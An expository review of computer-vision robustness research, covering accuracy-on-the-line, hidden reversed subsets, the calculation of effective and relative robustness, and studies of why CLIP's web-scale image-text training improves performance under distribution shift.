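Researchers often use shifted test sets to check whether a training method stops models from relying on spurious correlations. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that a test set cannot do this if it shows a strong positive linear relation between original and shifted accuracy. If models that exploit every correlation in the training data also do best after the shift, the shift has not penalised them. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the spurious correlation reverses or becomes much weaker in the shifted data.

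Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis, and the model learned to detect the tube. It would also score well at a second hospital where most diagnosed patients already have tubes, but it would fail on patients who still need a diagnosis. Salaudeen and colleagues found that many of the image datasets in two widely used collections, DomainBed and WILDS, show the linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, and they recommend prioritizing datasets that do not.

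The argument undermines the inference, from a line on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, that models do not rely on harmful shortcuts. These sets remain useful because they measure how much accuracy models lose on new photographs. A dataset without a line is not necessarily a good test either. The first version of iWildCam had no clear line because its ID test set contained near-copies, which have nothing to do with spurious correlations.

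### Reversals hidden in an average

A positive line may also conceal a reversal on some of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such images with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record which shifted images each one gets right.
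2. Choose a subset size, then let an optimiser pick the images for which the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset is lowest.
3. Check the correlation on models that played no part in the selection.

On chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The table gives, for each dataset, the largest subset in which the correlation reached −0.3.

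| Dataset | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects in photographs) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
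| PACS (sketches of objects) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation stayed positive in random subsets, so the reversal does not come from taking fewer images. It was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the method did not simply collect hard or mislabelled ones. The reversal on X-rays persisted, though its strength changed, when images were selected with some families of networks and tested on others. In Terra Incognita, the selected pictures included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out tended to show a bobcat in the centre in daylight.

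A small group of images on which better models do worse can give a much larger subset a negative correlation, so better models need not do worse on all 55,000 X-rays. Suppose better models score 10 points lower than weaker ones on 1,000 images and exactly the same on another 9,000. Their accuracy on all 10,000 is then one point lower, and the correlation can still be close to −1.

In the Gaussian model, this failure also means that part of the data does not share the same $\alpha$. The images with a positive $\alpha$ outweigh the rest, so the average still forms a line. Some researchers conclude that a correlation that holds on average is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues reply that it still harms people in the subset where it fails. In the X-ray data, models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. For a hospital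 that treats many such patients, overall accuracy would favour the wrong model.

None of the seven test sets in the table is an ImageNet test set such as ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. It is not known whether the lines on those sets also hide reversed subsets, and the method takes a lot of compute, since the team trained up to 4,200 models for a single dataset.

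## Effective robustness: definition, calculation and first results

Taori and colleagues used the line as a baseline to separate training methods that make a model better at ImageNet in general from methods that help with shifted images in particular. They define a model's effective robustness as how far its accuracy on shifted images is above the line.

### How to calculate it

Their example has two classifiers. Model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly better on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points to the shift and A loses only 5. Effective robustness compares each model with an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy:

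$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ is the baseline, which turns a standard accuracy into an expected shifted accuracy. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a group of ordinary models and measure their accuracy on both test sets, using the same classes on each.
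2. Convert all the accuracies to logits and fit a straight line, $\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$.
3. Put the new model's standard accuracy into the line, convert the result back to a percentage and subtract it from the model's measured accuracy on the shifted set.

The table works through the two models with an invented line, $\text{logit}(\beta) = 0.9 \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_1) - 0.6$.

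| Model | Standard accuracy | Its logit | Logit from the line | Expected shifted accuracy | Measured | $\rho$ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1.39 | 0.65 | 65.6% | 75% | +9.4 |
| B | 90% | 2.20 | 1.38 | 79.9% | 76% | −3.9 |

A is well above the line and B is below it. In this example, an ordinary model at 80% has a $\rho$ of zero but still loses 14.4 points, while A loses 9.4 fewer.

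### When effective robustness rises and the model gets worse

Suppose an ordinary model sits on the invented line at 80% and 65.6%, and a new training method moves it to 70% and 60%. The line gives 54.1% for a 70% model, so $\rho$ rises from zero to +5.9 points, although the model now gets fewer pictures right on both test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model $f'$ trained with the method to the same model $f$ trained without it:

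$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

In the example $\tau$ is −5.6 points. They consider a method useful only if both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are positive.

Adversarial training often narrows the accuracy gap between two test sets while lowering accuracy on both. At each training step, a program searches for the small pixel change that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered picture. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained this way, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 4 on a 0–255 scale. Its accuracy fell from 36.1% to 31.4% on renditions and from 92.1% to 74.9% on photographs of the same 200 classes. The gap between the two shrank from 56.0 to 43.5 points, which could be mistaken for an improvement.

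The adversarially trained ResNet-50 almost certainly has higher effective robustness than the ordinary one as well. On the logit scale, its accuracy is 1.36 lower on photographs but only 0.21 lower on renditions. If the ordinary ResNet-50 lies on the line, the adversarially trained one lies above it whenever the slope is more than about 0.15. For comparison, the slope for ImageNetV2 is close to 1.

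### 204 models in 213 test conditions

Taori and colleagues ran 204 pretrained models in 213 test conditions, which gave about a billion predictions. They list 78 standard models, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, 86 models with a robustness intervention and 30 models trained on much more data than ImageNet, which adds up to 194 rather than 204. They fit the line only to the standard models.

Most of the test conditions are synthetic shifts, such as corruptions at five strengths, pictures repainted in other styles and adversarial attacks. The natural shifts are ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests from two collections of video clips, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each collection, one test uses a single frame per clip, and the other checks up to 20 similar neighbouring frames and counts the clip as wrong if the model misclassifies any of them.

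Most interventions gave little or nothing on the natural shifts. The table shows the published $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 for some of the models.

| Model | ImageNet accuracy (%) | $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.13 | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 77.54 | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 76.66 | +0.73 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | −0.08 |
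| ResNet-50 with adversarial training | 62.42 | +0.53 |
| ResNet-101, 300 million Google images | 79.20 | −0.23 |
| BiT-M ResNet-101x3, full ImageNet collection | 84.78 | −1.35 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32x8d), 1 billion Instagram images | 82.69 | +1.59 |
| EfficientNet-L2, 300 million Google images | 88.32 | +1.11 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.18 | +2.09 |

The largest gains came from extra data, but they were small and uneven. Two models in the table were trained on the same 300 million Google images. One of them, EfficientNet-L2, has a $\rho$ of +1.11, while the other is slightly below the line. EfficientNet-L2's accuracy drops by 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6.

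Gains of this size are hard to tell from noise. The standard models scatter from about −0.9 to +1.0 around the line. Four ResNet-50 networks in the testbed had ordinary training on the full training set, and their $\rho$ ranges from −0.77 to +0.31. DeepAugment's +0.73 is therefore 0.4 to 1.5 points better, depending on which of these networks is the baseline. The four Instagram models all lie between 1.2 and 1.6, and that consistency is better evidence of a real effect than any single score.

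### Video frames

Adversarial training raised $\rho$ on the tests with neighbouring video frames. This makes sense because consecutive frames differ by small changes in many pixels, much like the altered images used in training. Adversarially trained ResNet-50 models had an average $\rho$ of +4.3 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and +3.9 on YTBB-Robust. Their average $\tau$ was −8.5 and −0.7 points respectively, so an ordinary ResNet-50 would usually have been the better choice on both sets.

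Some data augmentations did better on the single frames of YTBB-Robust. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images had a $\rho$ of 5.4 points and a $\tau$ of 6.3, and one trained on greyscale images had a $\rho$ of 6.9 and a $\tau$ of 1.8. These gains did not carry over consistently to the other natural shifts. The team later corrected a bug that had made some models' accuracies on this set erratic, so the figures should be read with some caution.

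### Do gains on synthetic shifts carry over?

Collecting new photographs is expensive, so a synthetic test that predicted natural robustness would be useful. Taori and colleagues compared the robustness of all the non-standard models to synthetic shifts with their $\rho$ on ImageNetV2. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial attacks and 0.24 for image corruptions, so corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation in $\rho$. One ResNet-50, trained on images with Gaussian noise, contrast changes, motion blur and JPEG compression, had a $\rho$ of 13.3 points on ImageNet-C and 0.05 on ImageNetV2.

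The correlations are low partly because there was little effective robustness to predict. On ImageNetV2, most interventions have a $\rho$ within about a percentage point of zero, no further than the standard models, so much of the variation may be noise. The correlation with corruption robustness was higher on the single video frames, at 0.61 for ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 0.52 for YTBB-Robust. On ObjectNet, a harder natural shift, it was −0.01.

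Even if accuracy on a corruption correlates strongly with accuracy on another test, training on that corruption may not help on the other test. Earlier researchers had reported a correlation near 0.95 between accuracy on colour changes and accuracy on video. Taori and colleagues attribute much of this to ordinary accuracy, since a better classifier does better on both tests. They also examined a model trained on pictures with altered colour saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy on such pictures, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but it lost 18 points on video, compared with 19.

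### The exception: renditions

ImageNet-R appeared shortly after Taori and colleagues submitted their paper, and they added it to the final version. Some interventions worked on this test set. The best known is DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced with ImageNet-R. It passes each training picture through a network built to compress or enlarge images, while randomly damaging that network, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output still shows the object, but with unusual distortions. The classifier then trains on the clean pictures and two distorted copies of the dataset, one from each kind of network.

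DeepAugment lowered ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 57.8%, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. Error on photographs of the same classes barely changed, from 7.9% to 8.0%, so almost all of the improvement counts as effective robustness. Taori and colleagues calculated a $\rho$ of 10.2 points for this network and 11.2 for a larger one, a ResNeXt-101.

Adversarial training gave the largest $\rho$ on ImageNet-R of any method without extra data. One such model, which also has layers that remove noise from the network's internal signals, had a $\rho$ of 22.7 points and a $\tau$ of 5.7. On ImageNetV2, models of this type have a $\rho$ between −0.1 and +0.4. Even on renditions, adversarial training does not reliably help. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested classified fewer of them correctly than the ordinary ResNet-50.

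Training on extra data again gave the highest $\rho$, up to 29.1 points, though renditions among the Instagram pictures may explain some of that. But several networks trained on a large Flickr collection or on the full ImageNet collection had a $\rho$ near or below zero.

### No method helps everywhere

Hendrycks and colleagues took the ImageNet-R results as clear evidence against the view that interventions cannot help with natural shifts. They also gathered 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and every method that helped on ImageNet-C helped on these too. But the same methods did little on two other test sets. DeepAugment raised the error on the French shop fronts by 2.4 points. DeepFashion Remixed consists of photographs of clothes that vary in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden, and the methods improved results on its shifted pictures about as much as on ordinary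 ones.

The table is their own summary, which they describe as highly simplified. A plus means the evidence favours the method, and a minus means there is no evidence for it or some evidence against it.

| Method | ImageNet-C | Blurry photographs | ImageNet-R | DeepFashion Remixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models | + | + | + | − |
| Self-attention (layers that relate distant parts of a picture) | + | + | − | − |
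| Varied data augmentation | + | + | + | − |
| Pretraining on more data | + | + | − | − |

A plus here does not mean a positive $\rho$, because larger models are usually also more accurate on ordinary photographs, and some of their gain may be movement along the line. Dünkel and colleagues found that larger models did better on CNS-Bench partly because of this higher accuracy. They also found that DeiT3, a vision transformer with a modern training recipe, was more robust than the convolutional network ConvNeXt despite being less accurate on ImageNet, a difference that ordinary accuracy cannot explain.

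The two teams disagree less than their wording suggests. Taori and colleagues concluded that interventions offered "little to no improvement" mainly from shifts in which the images are still ordinary photographs of objects. DeepAugment and AugMix distort local texture, which also changes in paintings and blurred photographs, but they do not teach a network what French shops look like. They do not always help when textures change, either. Zhang and colleagues found that both methods did no better than ordinary training on ImageNet-D. This may be partly because an ordinary ResNet-50 was part of the test set's filter.

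Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no method they tested consistently improves robustness, and ask researchers to test on several shifts at once. Their finding is also a reason not to summarise $\rho$ in one number. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) averages a model's accuracy over several shifts before fitting the line, so a method that gains ten points on renditions and none on new photographs would get a moderate score that matches neither result.

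### How much depends on the baseline

The line depends on which models count as standard, which is partly a matter of judgement. Taori and colleagues count EfficientNets trained with AutoAugment or RandAugment, which apply automatically chosen alterations to the training images, as standard, but they count ResNets trained with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, as having an intervention. Reclassifying such models would slightly change the line and therefore every model's $\rho$. The choice of standard test set also affects $\rho$, especially for models that were not trained on ImageNet.

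The limited range of the fit is a more serious problem for the best models. The most accurate standard model in the testbed has 84.7% accuracy on ImageNet, while EfficientNet-L2 has 88.3%, so the baseline for EfficientNet-L2 is an extrapolation. If the true line had a slope of 0.85 instead of 0.9 and met the invented line at 75% accuracy, the expected accuracy of a 90% model would be 79.0% instead of 79.9%. A small error in the slope can create or remove a gain of almost one point, which is about as large as most of the gains on ImageNetV2.

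One reviewer of Taori and colleagues' NeurIPS paper asked what researchers should do when a straight line on logit axes does not fit a new dataset. The team had already needed two lines for ImageNet-A, where the trend bends at ResNet-50. Another reviewer answered that a poor fit might be a good way to spot an interesting new test set. That is reasonable, but $\rho$ has little meaning on such a set. For example, the two accuracies are only loosely related on the tissue slides in Camelyon17, so any line would give some ordinary models a large positive $\rho$.

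The reviewer who asked about the fit also asked which model should serve as the comparison for $\tau$ when the intervention is a new architecture. In that case, there is no version of the same model without the intervention. A developer could then inflate $\tau$ by choosing a weak comparison model, so a published $\tau$ means little unless the paper names that model.

### Why the scale matters near 100%

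Effective robustness is a difference in percentage points, so its maximum possible value falls as standard accuracy rises. On the invented line, a model with 80% standard accuracy could have a $\rho$ of at most 34.4 points, because it cannot score above 100% on the shifted set. The limit is 11.4 points at 95% standard accuracy and 2.8 points at 99%.

The same distance above the line on logit axes also corresponds to fewer percentage points when accuracy is high. Model A, at 80% accuracy, lies 0.45 above the line, which equals 9.4 points. A model at 95% and equally far above the line would score 92.4% on the shifted set instead of the predicted 88.6%, a $\rho$ of only 3.8 points. In both cases the model has about 1.6 times as many right answers per mistake as the line predicts. The distance on logit axes is therefore also useful when comparing models with very different accuracies.

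Some researchers use the ratio of shifted to standard accuracy instead. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) calls this ratio "effective robustness". The paper mainly compares models of nearly equal standard accuracy, for which the ratio and $\rho$ give the same ranking. For other models the rankings can differ, because the ratio does not account for the line. Two models on the invented line with standard accuracies of 80% and 95% have ratios of 0.82 and 0.93, although neither has any effective robustness.

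### Later tests with newer models

Later researchers mostly confirmed the pattern on ImageNetV2. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) describe models with a $\rho$ above one point as exceedingly rare. One of their fully trained networks, pretrained on 300 million Google images, had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) compared 55 pretrained models with a baseline of 78 models trained from scratch. The highest $\rho$ on ImageNetV2 was 1.80 points, while some of the same models gained substantially on ImageNet-Sketch. Pretraining seems to help more with a large change of style than with new photographs of the same kind.

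*Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) found that interventions often failed to improve $\rho$ and $\tau$ together in few-shot settings, where a model learns from only a few labelled images per class.

*A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models* (Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, 2022) applied a different criterion to more than 200 models, requiring at least 75% accuracy on ImageNet and at least 90% of that accuracy under shift. Three models passed on natural shifts, all trained on images with captions, and none passed on synthetic shifts. Because the criterion is a ratio, it favours models that are already very accurate, and even an ordinary model at 95% on the invented line would pass.

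### Effective robustness or plain accuracy?

Someone choosing a classifier should care about plain accuracy on images like their own. Of the first two models, B is one point more accurate on the shifted images, although its $\rho$ is negative. On ImageNet-R, the most accurate model without extra data was trained with AdvProp, which uses altered pictures alongside the ordinary ones. It classifies 57.8% of the renditions correctly and has a $\rho$ of only 7.5 points, while the less accurate adversarially trained model has a $\rho$ of 22.7 points.

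ImageNet accuracy is usually enough for choosing a model to classify new photographs of ordinary objects. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) found that ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet well, even for models pretrained on billions of images.

Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know why a model does well. Adding training images of the same kind leaves $\rho$ unchanged, as *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) also notes. A large $\rho$ therefore suggests a different cause, such as a change in the kind of images or the training method. If $\tau$ is also positive, a large $\rho$ can indicate that a method is worth developing before it produces the most accurate model.

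## CLIP and the gain from web-scale image–text data

Before CLIP, training methods rarely raised effective robustness on ImageNetV2 by more than one or two percentage points. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned web images, raised it by almost six, and its gains on several other test sets were far larger. CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in several ways, and researchers have tried to find out which difference produces the gain.

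### CLIP against a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best zero-shot CLIP model with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet labels. Both classify 76.2% of the ImageNet validation set correctly, so the gap in their accuracy on a shifted set is roughly CLIP's effective robustness there. The last column gives the change in CLIP's accuracy after the team fitted a classifier to ImageNet. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

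| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference | Change after fitting to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0.0 | +9.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 | −4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 | −3.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 | −2.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 | −1.9 |

The accuracy difference between CLIP and a ResNet-101 is largest on ImageNet-A, but it is least informative there because that set's filter lowers the ResNet-101's accuracy far more than CLIP's. The smallest difference, on ImageNetV2, is more informative than its size suggests, because ordinary models lie within about one point of the trend line on that set.

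The team also estimated that, on average over seven natural test sets, CLIP closes up to 75% of the "robustness gap", the distance between ordinary models and an ideal model that loses no accuracy under distribution shift. The share varies a lot between sets. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1, so CLIP closes about half of the gap. On ImageNet-Sketch, the losses are 51.0 and 16.0 points, so CLIP closes about 69%.

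OpenAI fitted the classifier by training only a final layer on ImageNet's labelled images, leaving CLIP's image network unchanged. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to 85.4%, but it fell on every shifted test set in the table except ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's procedure. OpenAI's explanation, in the post announcing CLIP, was that ordinary models "cheat" by optimising for the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam questions.

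The result is consistent with that explanation but does not prove it. Even after the fitting, CLIP classifies 84.2% of the renditions correctly, more than twice the ResNet-101's share, so it keeps most of its advantage. Radford and his co-authors also cautioned that the comparison does not show that supervised training on ImageNet causes the gap. CLIP's large and varied training set or its use of language could also explain it.

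The gain is mostly on natural shifts. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), all CLIP models had higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on these shifts, and higher relative robustness on every natural set except ImageNetV2. On the rest of the benchmark, CLIP generally did no better than the corresponding standard models.

### Five candidate causes

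In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and their co-authors tried to separate five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of language during training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss, which trains CLIP to match images with their captions.

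The team ruled out training set size because earlier experiments had found that models trained on subsets of ImageNet stay on the same line. Those experiments used at most ImageNet's 1.28 million images, so applying the result to 400 million images was an extrapolation at the time.

Cherti and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning*, found that larger models, larger datasets and longer training all improve CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. By their fitted curves, each doubling of training compute removes about 7% to 10% of the errors on ImageNet and about 9% to 15% of those on five shifted sets. The ranges come from fitting OpenAI's models and open reproductions separately. Accuracy would rise on both kinds of test even if scaling only moved models along the trend line relating ImageNet accuracy to shifted accuracy, so the curves alone don't show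 whether scale adds effective robustness.

### ImageNet-Captions

Testing the role of language requires training two models on the same images, one with captions and one with class labels. No suitable dataset existed, so Fang et al. recovered the original text that accompanied ImageNet's photographs.

1. **Find the Flickr pictures.** An ImageNet release from 2011 lists a web address for each of 14,197,122 images. Keeping only Flickr addresses and the 1,000 competition classes left 642,147 images, with every class represented except "teddy bear".
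2. **Match them to the training set.** The team removed images that were not in the 2012 training set, along with text that contained profanity. This left 463,622 images.
3. **Recover the text.** Flickr's programming interface supplied the title, description and tags that each photographer had written.

The text is typical of the web. A picture of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and one of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER". The class name appears in the text for 94% of the images, usually in the tags, and about 90% of the captions are in English.

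The team then trained a ResNet-50 image network on the same pictures in two ways, as part of a CLIP model with captions and as a classifier with class labels. On most natural shifts, the two kinds of model fell on roughly the same line, so captions gave no clear gain in robustness over class labels. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

The CLIP model trained on Flickr text reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, against 48.7% for the model trained with labels. Replacing the Flickr text with a bare sentence containing the class name raised CLIP's accuracy to 50.5%, so the loose wording of real captions seems to have made the task harder.

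To test whether 463,622 captions were too few to teach a text network much, the team started the text network from OpenAI's released weights, which had been trained on 400 million captions, and trained the image network from scratch on ImageNet's pictures. Accuracy improved but effective robustness did not, whether or not the text network was trained further.

### Almost the same result without a language model

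The opposite experiment starts from YFCC-15M, a set of 14,829,396 Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, on which CLIP training does produce robustness. Fang et al. first trained a vision transformer on the images without the text, using SimCLR, which teaches a network to give two altered copies of an image similar features.

To turn the network into a classifier, a program searched each caption for ImageNet class names and their synonyms. It labeled a picture only if the caption matched exactly one class, and discarded the rest. This crude search kept 1,694,125 pictures, 11.4% of the total, covering 953 classes. The classes were badly unbalanced, with 280,351 pictures in the most common and one in the rarest.

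| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on shifted sets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with a text network | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels from caption search | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models were trained on the same images with different methods and have similar effective robustness. Models trained on YFCC consistently have more effective robustness than models trained on ImageNet, so the training images mattered more than the method.

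This experiment still uses some language, because the labels come from captions, but the team removed the text network and everything it might learn about the meaning of sentences. They conclude that captions help indirectly. With captions, nobody has to sort web pictures into consistent classes by hand, so it is practical to train on a much wider variety of them.

### Prompts and the contrastive loss

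To study the role of language at test time, Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred variations of the prompts (the sentences that contain the class names) on a trained CLIP model. They used the original sentences, bare class names, or class names surrounded by random words. They also took the class names from different lists and averaged over 1 to 80 sentences per class.

Some bad prompts raised CLIP's effective robustness, but only by sharply lowering its accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses has the same effect, and replacing half of ResNet-50's answers with random classes similarly lifts it above the line fitted to standard models. Prompts therefore affect CLIP's accuracy but don't explain its robustness.

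To test whether the loss function explained the gain, the team evaluated SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, which learn by comparing altered copies of images, after pretraining them on ImageNet. The methods differ considerably in their details, but all showed little or no effective robustness. That leaves the training images as the main cause, which the YFCC result also supports.

The weak point of this evidence is the models' low accuracy. Those trained on ImageNet-Captions and YFCC classify about a third to a half of ImageNet correctly, while OpenAI's best CLIP classifies 76.2% correctly. Applying the conclusion to that model assumes that the lines stay straight and in the same order up to its higher accuracy.

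### Mixing sources dilutes robustness

To compare sources of training images, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with ResNet-50 image networks on six public sources in *Quality Not Quantity* and drew a separate line for each. The table's last column names the shifted sets on which each source stood out.

| Source | Image–text pairs | Origin | Stood out on |
|---|---|---|---|
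| YFCC | 15 million | Flickr | – |
| LAION | 15 million | Web pages from the Common Crawl archive | ImageNet-R |
| Conceptual Captions | 12 million | Unspecified web pages | ImageNet-R |
| RedCaps | 12 million | 350 Reddit forums | ObjectNet |
| Shutterstock | 15 million | A stock-picture site | ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R |
| WIT | 5 million | Wikipedia | – |

No data source was best on every test set. RedCaps may have led on ObjectNet because its makers chose forums where people mostly post photos of objects rather than people, but the study does not test that explanation. Wikipedia's carefully curated images did not necessarily beat sources with minimal filtering.

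Nguyen et al. combined 7.5 million pairs from YFCC with 7.5 million from LAION. Models trained on the mixture fell on a line between those of the two sources, so mixing did not combine the strengths of both. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. Using all 30 million pairs gave almost the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. This is stronger evidence against dataset size as the cause of the gain than the ImageNet subsets provided.

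The same happened when the team trained two models separately and averaged their outputs. With equal weights, the averaged outputs fell on the line of a single model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how a new data source would change robustness by training a model on the new data alone, averaging its outputs with the existing model's, and checking where the result falls.

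The team's mathematical model, a simple two-class problem like the Gaussian one behind the linear relation, also predicts dilution. The earlier example with an object and a misleading background suggests why. If a classifier learns from one source to ignore the background and from another to weigh it as heavily as the object, it may learn a weight in between from a mixture of the two, and its accuracy after the shift is then in between too.

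"Dilution" is a fair word when a developer cares about one shift and knows which data source is best for it. Someone who needs reasonable accuracy on both sketches and household objects may prefer a model with intermediate results on both to a model that excels at one.

### Captions and small data budgets

Other researchers agree that captions are unnecessary. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) compared vision–language models with convolutional networks trained on class labels extracted from the same captions, and found that the convolutional networks could be more robust.

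In a follow-up, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* whether robust classification requires 400 million images. They built JANuS, four datasets covering the same 100 ImageNet classes, with images drawn from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC, and gave each image both a label and a caption. They filled gaps in the ImageNet portion with more than 50,000 new images that they labelled themselves. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained with labels on 2.4 million of these images had about the same accuracy and robustness as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50.

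The JANuS model needed far fewer training images than CLIP, but for a narrower task. It distinguishes only 100 classes, and its tests on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover just the 35 classes that those sets share with JANuS. CLIP was trained on a much wider range of subjects. The 2.4 million JANuS images also included web pictures from LAION and YFCC, so the result fits the view that the variety of images matters more than their number.

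The strongest case for captions comes from a 2022 study by Santurkar and co-authors, which Feuer and colleagues summarise. Given a large enough dataset and descriptive, consistently worded captions, models trained with captions were more robust than SimCLR models trained on images alone. That study tested transfer, in which a model adapts to a new task, while Fang and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a SimCLR model later trained on labels derived from captions. Both results can hold, because an image network may learn things from good captions that it doesn't learn from unlabelled images, and may learn most of the same things from simple labels.

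### What CLIP's features contain

*Interpreting CLIP* looks for something inside robust models that other models lack. It examines 39 models, including CLIP models trained on six large datasets, versions of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, the CLIP models from the ImageNet-Captions experiment, and ordinary classifiers.

For each picture, the image network produces a list of $d$ numbers, $h_1$ to $h_d$. In many robust models, a few of these numbers are vastly larger than the rest for nearly every picture, and the team calls them outlier features. It detects them with kurtosis, a measure of how extreme the largest values in a list are:

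$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the list. A thousand numbers drawn from a bell curve have a kurtosis of about 3. Replacing one of them with a value 30 standard deviations from the centre raises the kurtosis to about 225.

Ordinary classifiers and the ImageNet-Captions models had kurtosis near 3. Many robust CLIP models had far higher values, including some with convolutional networks, where nobody had reported outlier features before. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness. Since kurtosis can be measured without shifted images, the team suggests it as a quick check on an unfamiliar model. A high value suggests robustness, but a low one is less conclusive because not every robust model had outlier features.

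The team also looked for the direction in feature space that matters most to each classifier. In both of OpenAI's smaller vision transformers, that direction responded most strongly to "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated" surfaces, and in OpenAI's ResNet-50 to knitted and chequered ones. After fine-tuning, the top concepts were ones such as a tennis court or a mountain pass. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that robustness comes from ignoring texture, because CLIP's most important direction represents texture, though of a generic kind that does not belong to any particular class.

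Language did affect the features. The team counted how many of 1,197 labelled concepts, from colours to whole scenes, each model represented clearly. Zero-shot CLIP models represented more than ordinary classifiers did, but so did two of the three ImageNet-Captions models, which are not robust. The third, whose training captions also included photographers' tags, represented barely more concepts than an ordinary ResNet-50. The number of concepts therefore seems to depend on the kind of text used in training, and models that represent more concepts are not necessarily more robust.

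### Recent tests of architecture and data selection

Radford and colleagues found that the design and size of the image network did not affect the robustness of their CLIP models. Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *CLIMP*. They replaced CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks, which read an image's patches in sequence and keep a running summary instead of comparing every patch with every other. They trained all models on the same 12 million image–text pairs from Conceptual Captions. The best Mamba model averaged 35.2% accuracy over five ImageNet variants, against 33.2% for the best transformer.

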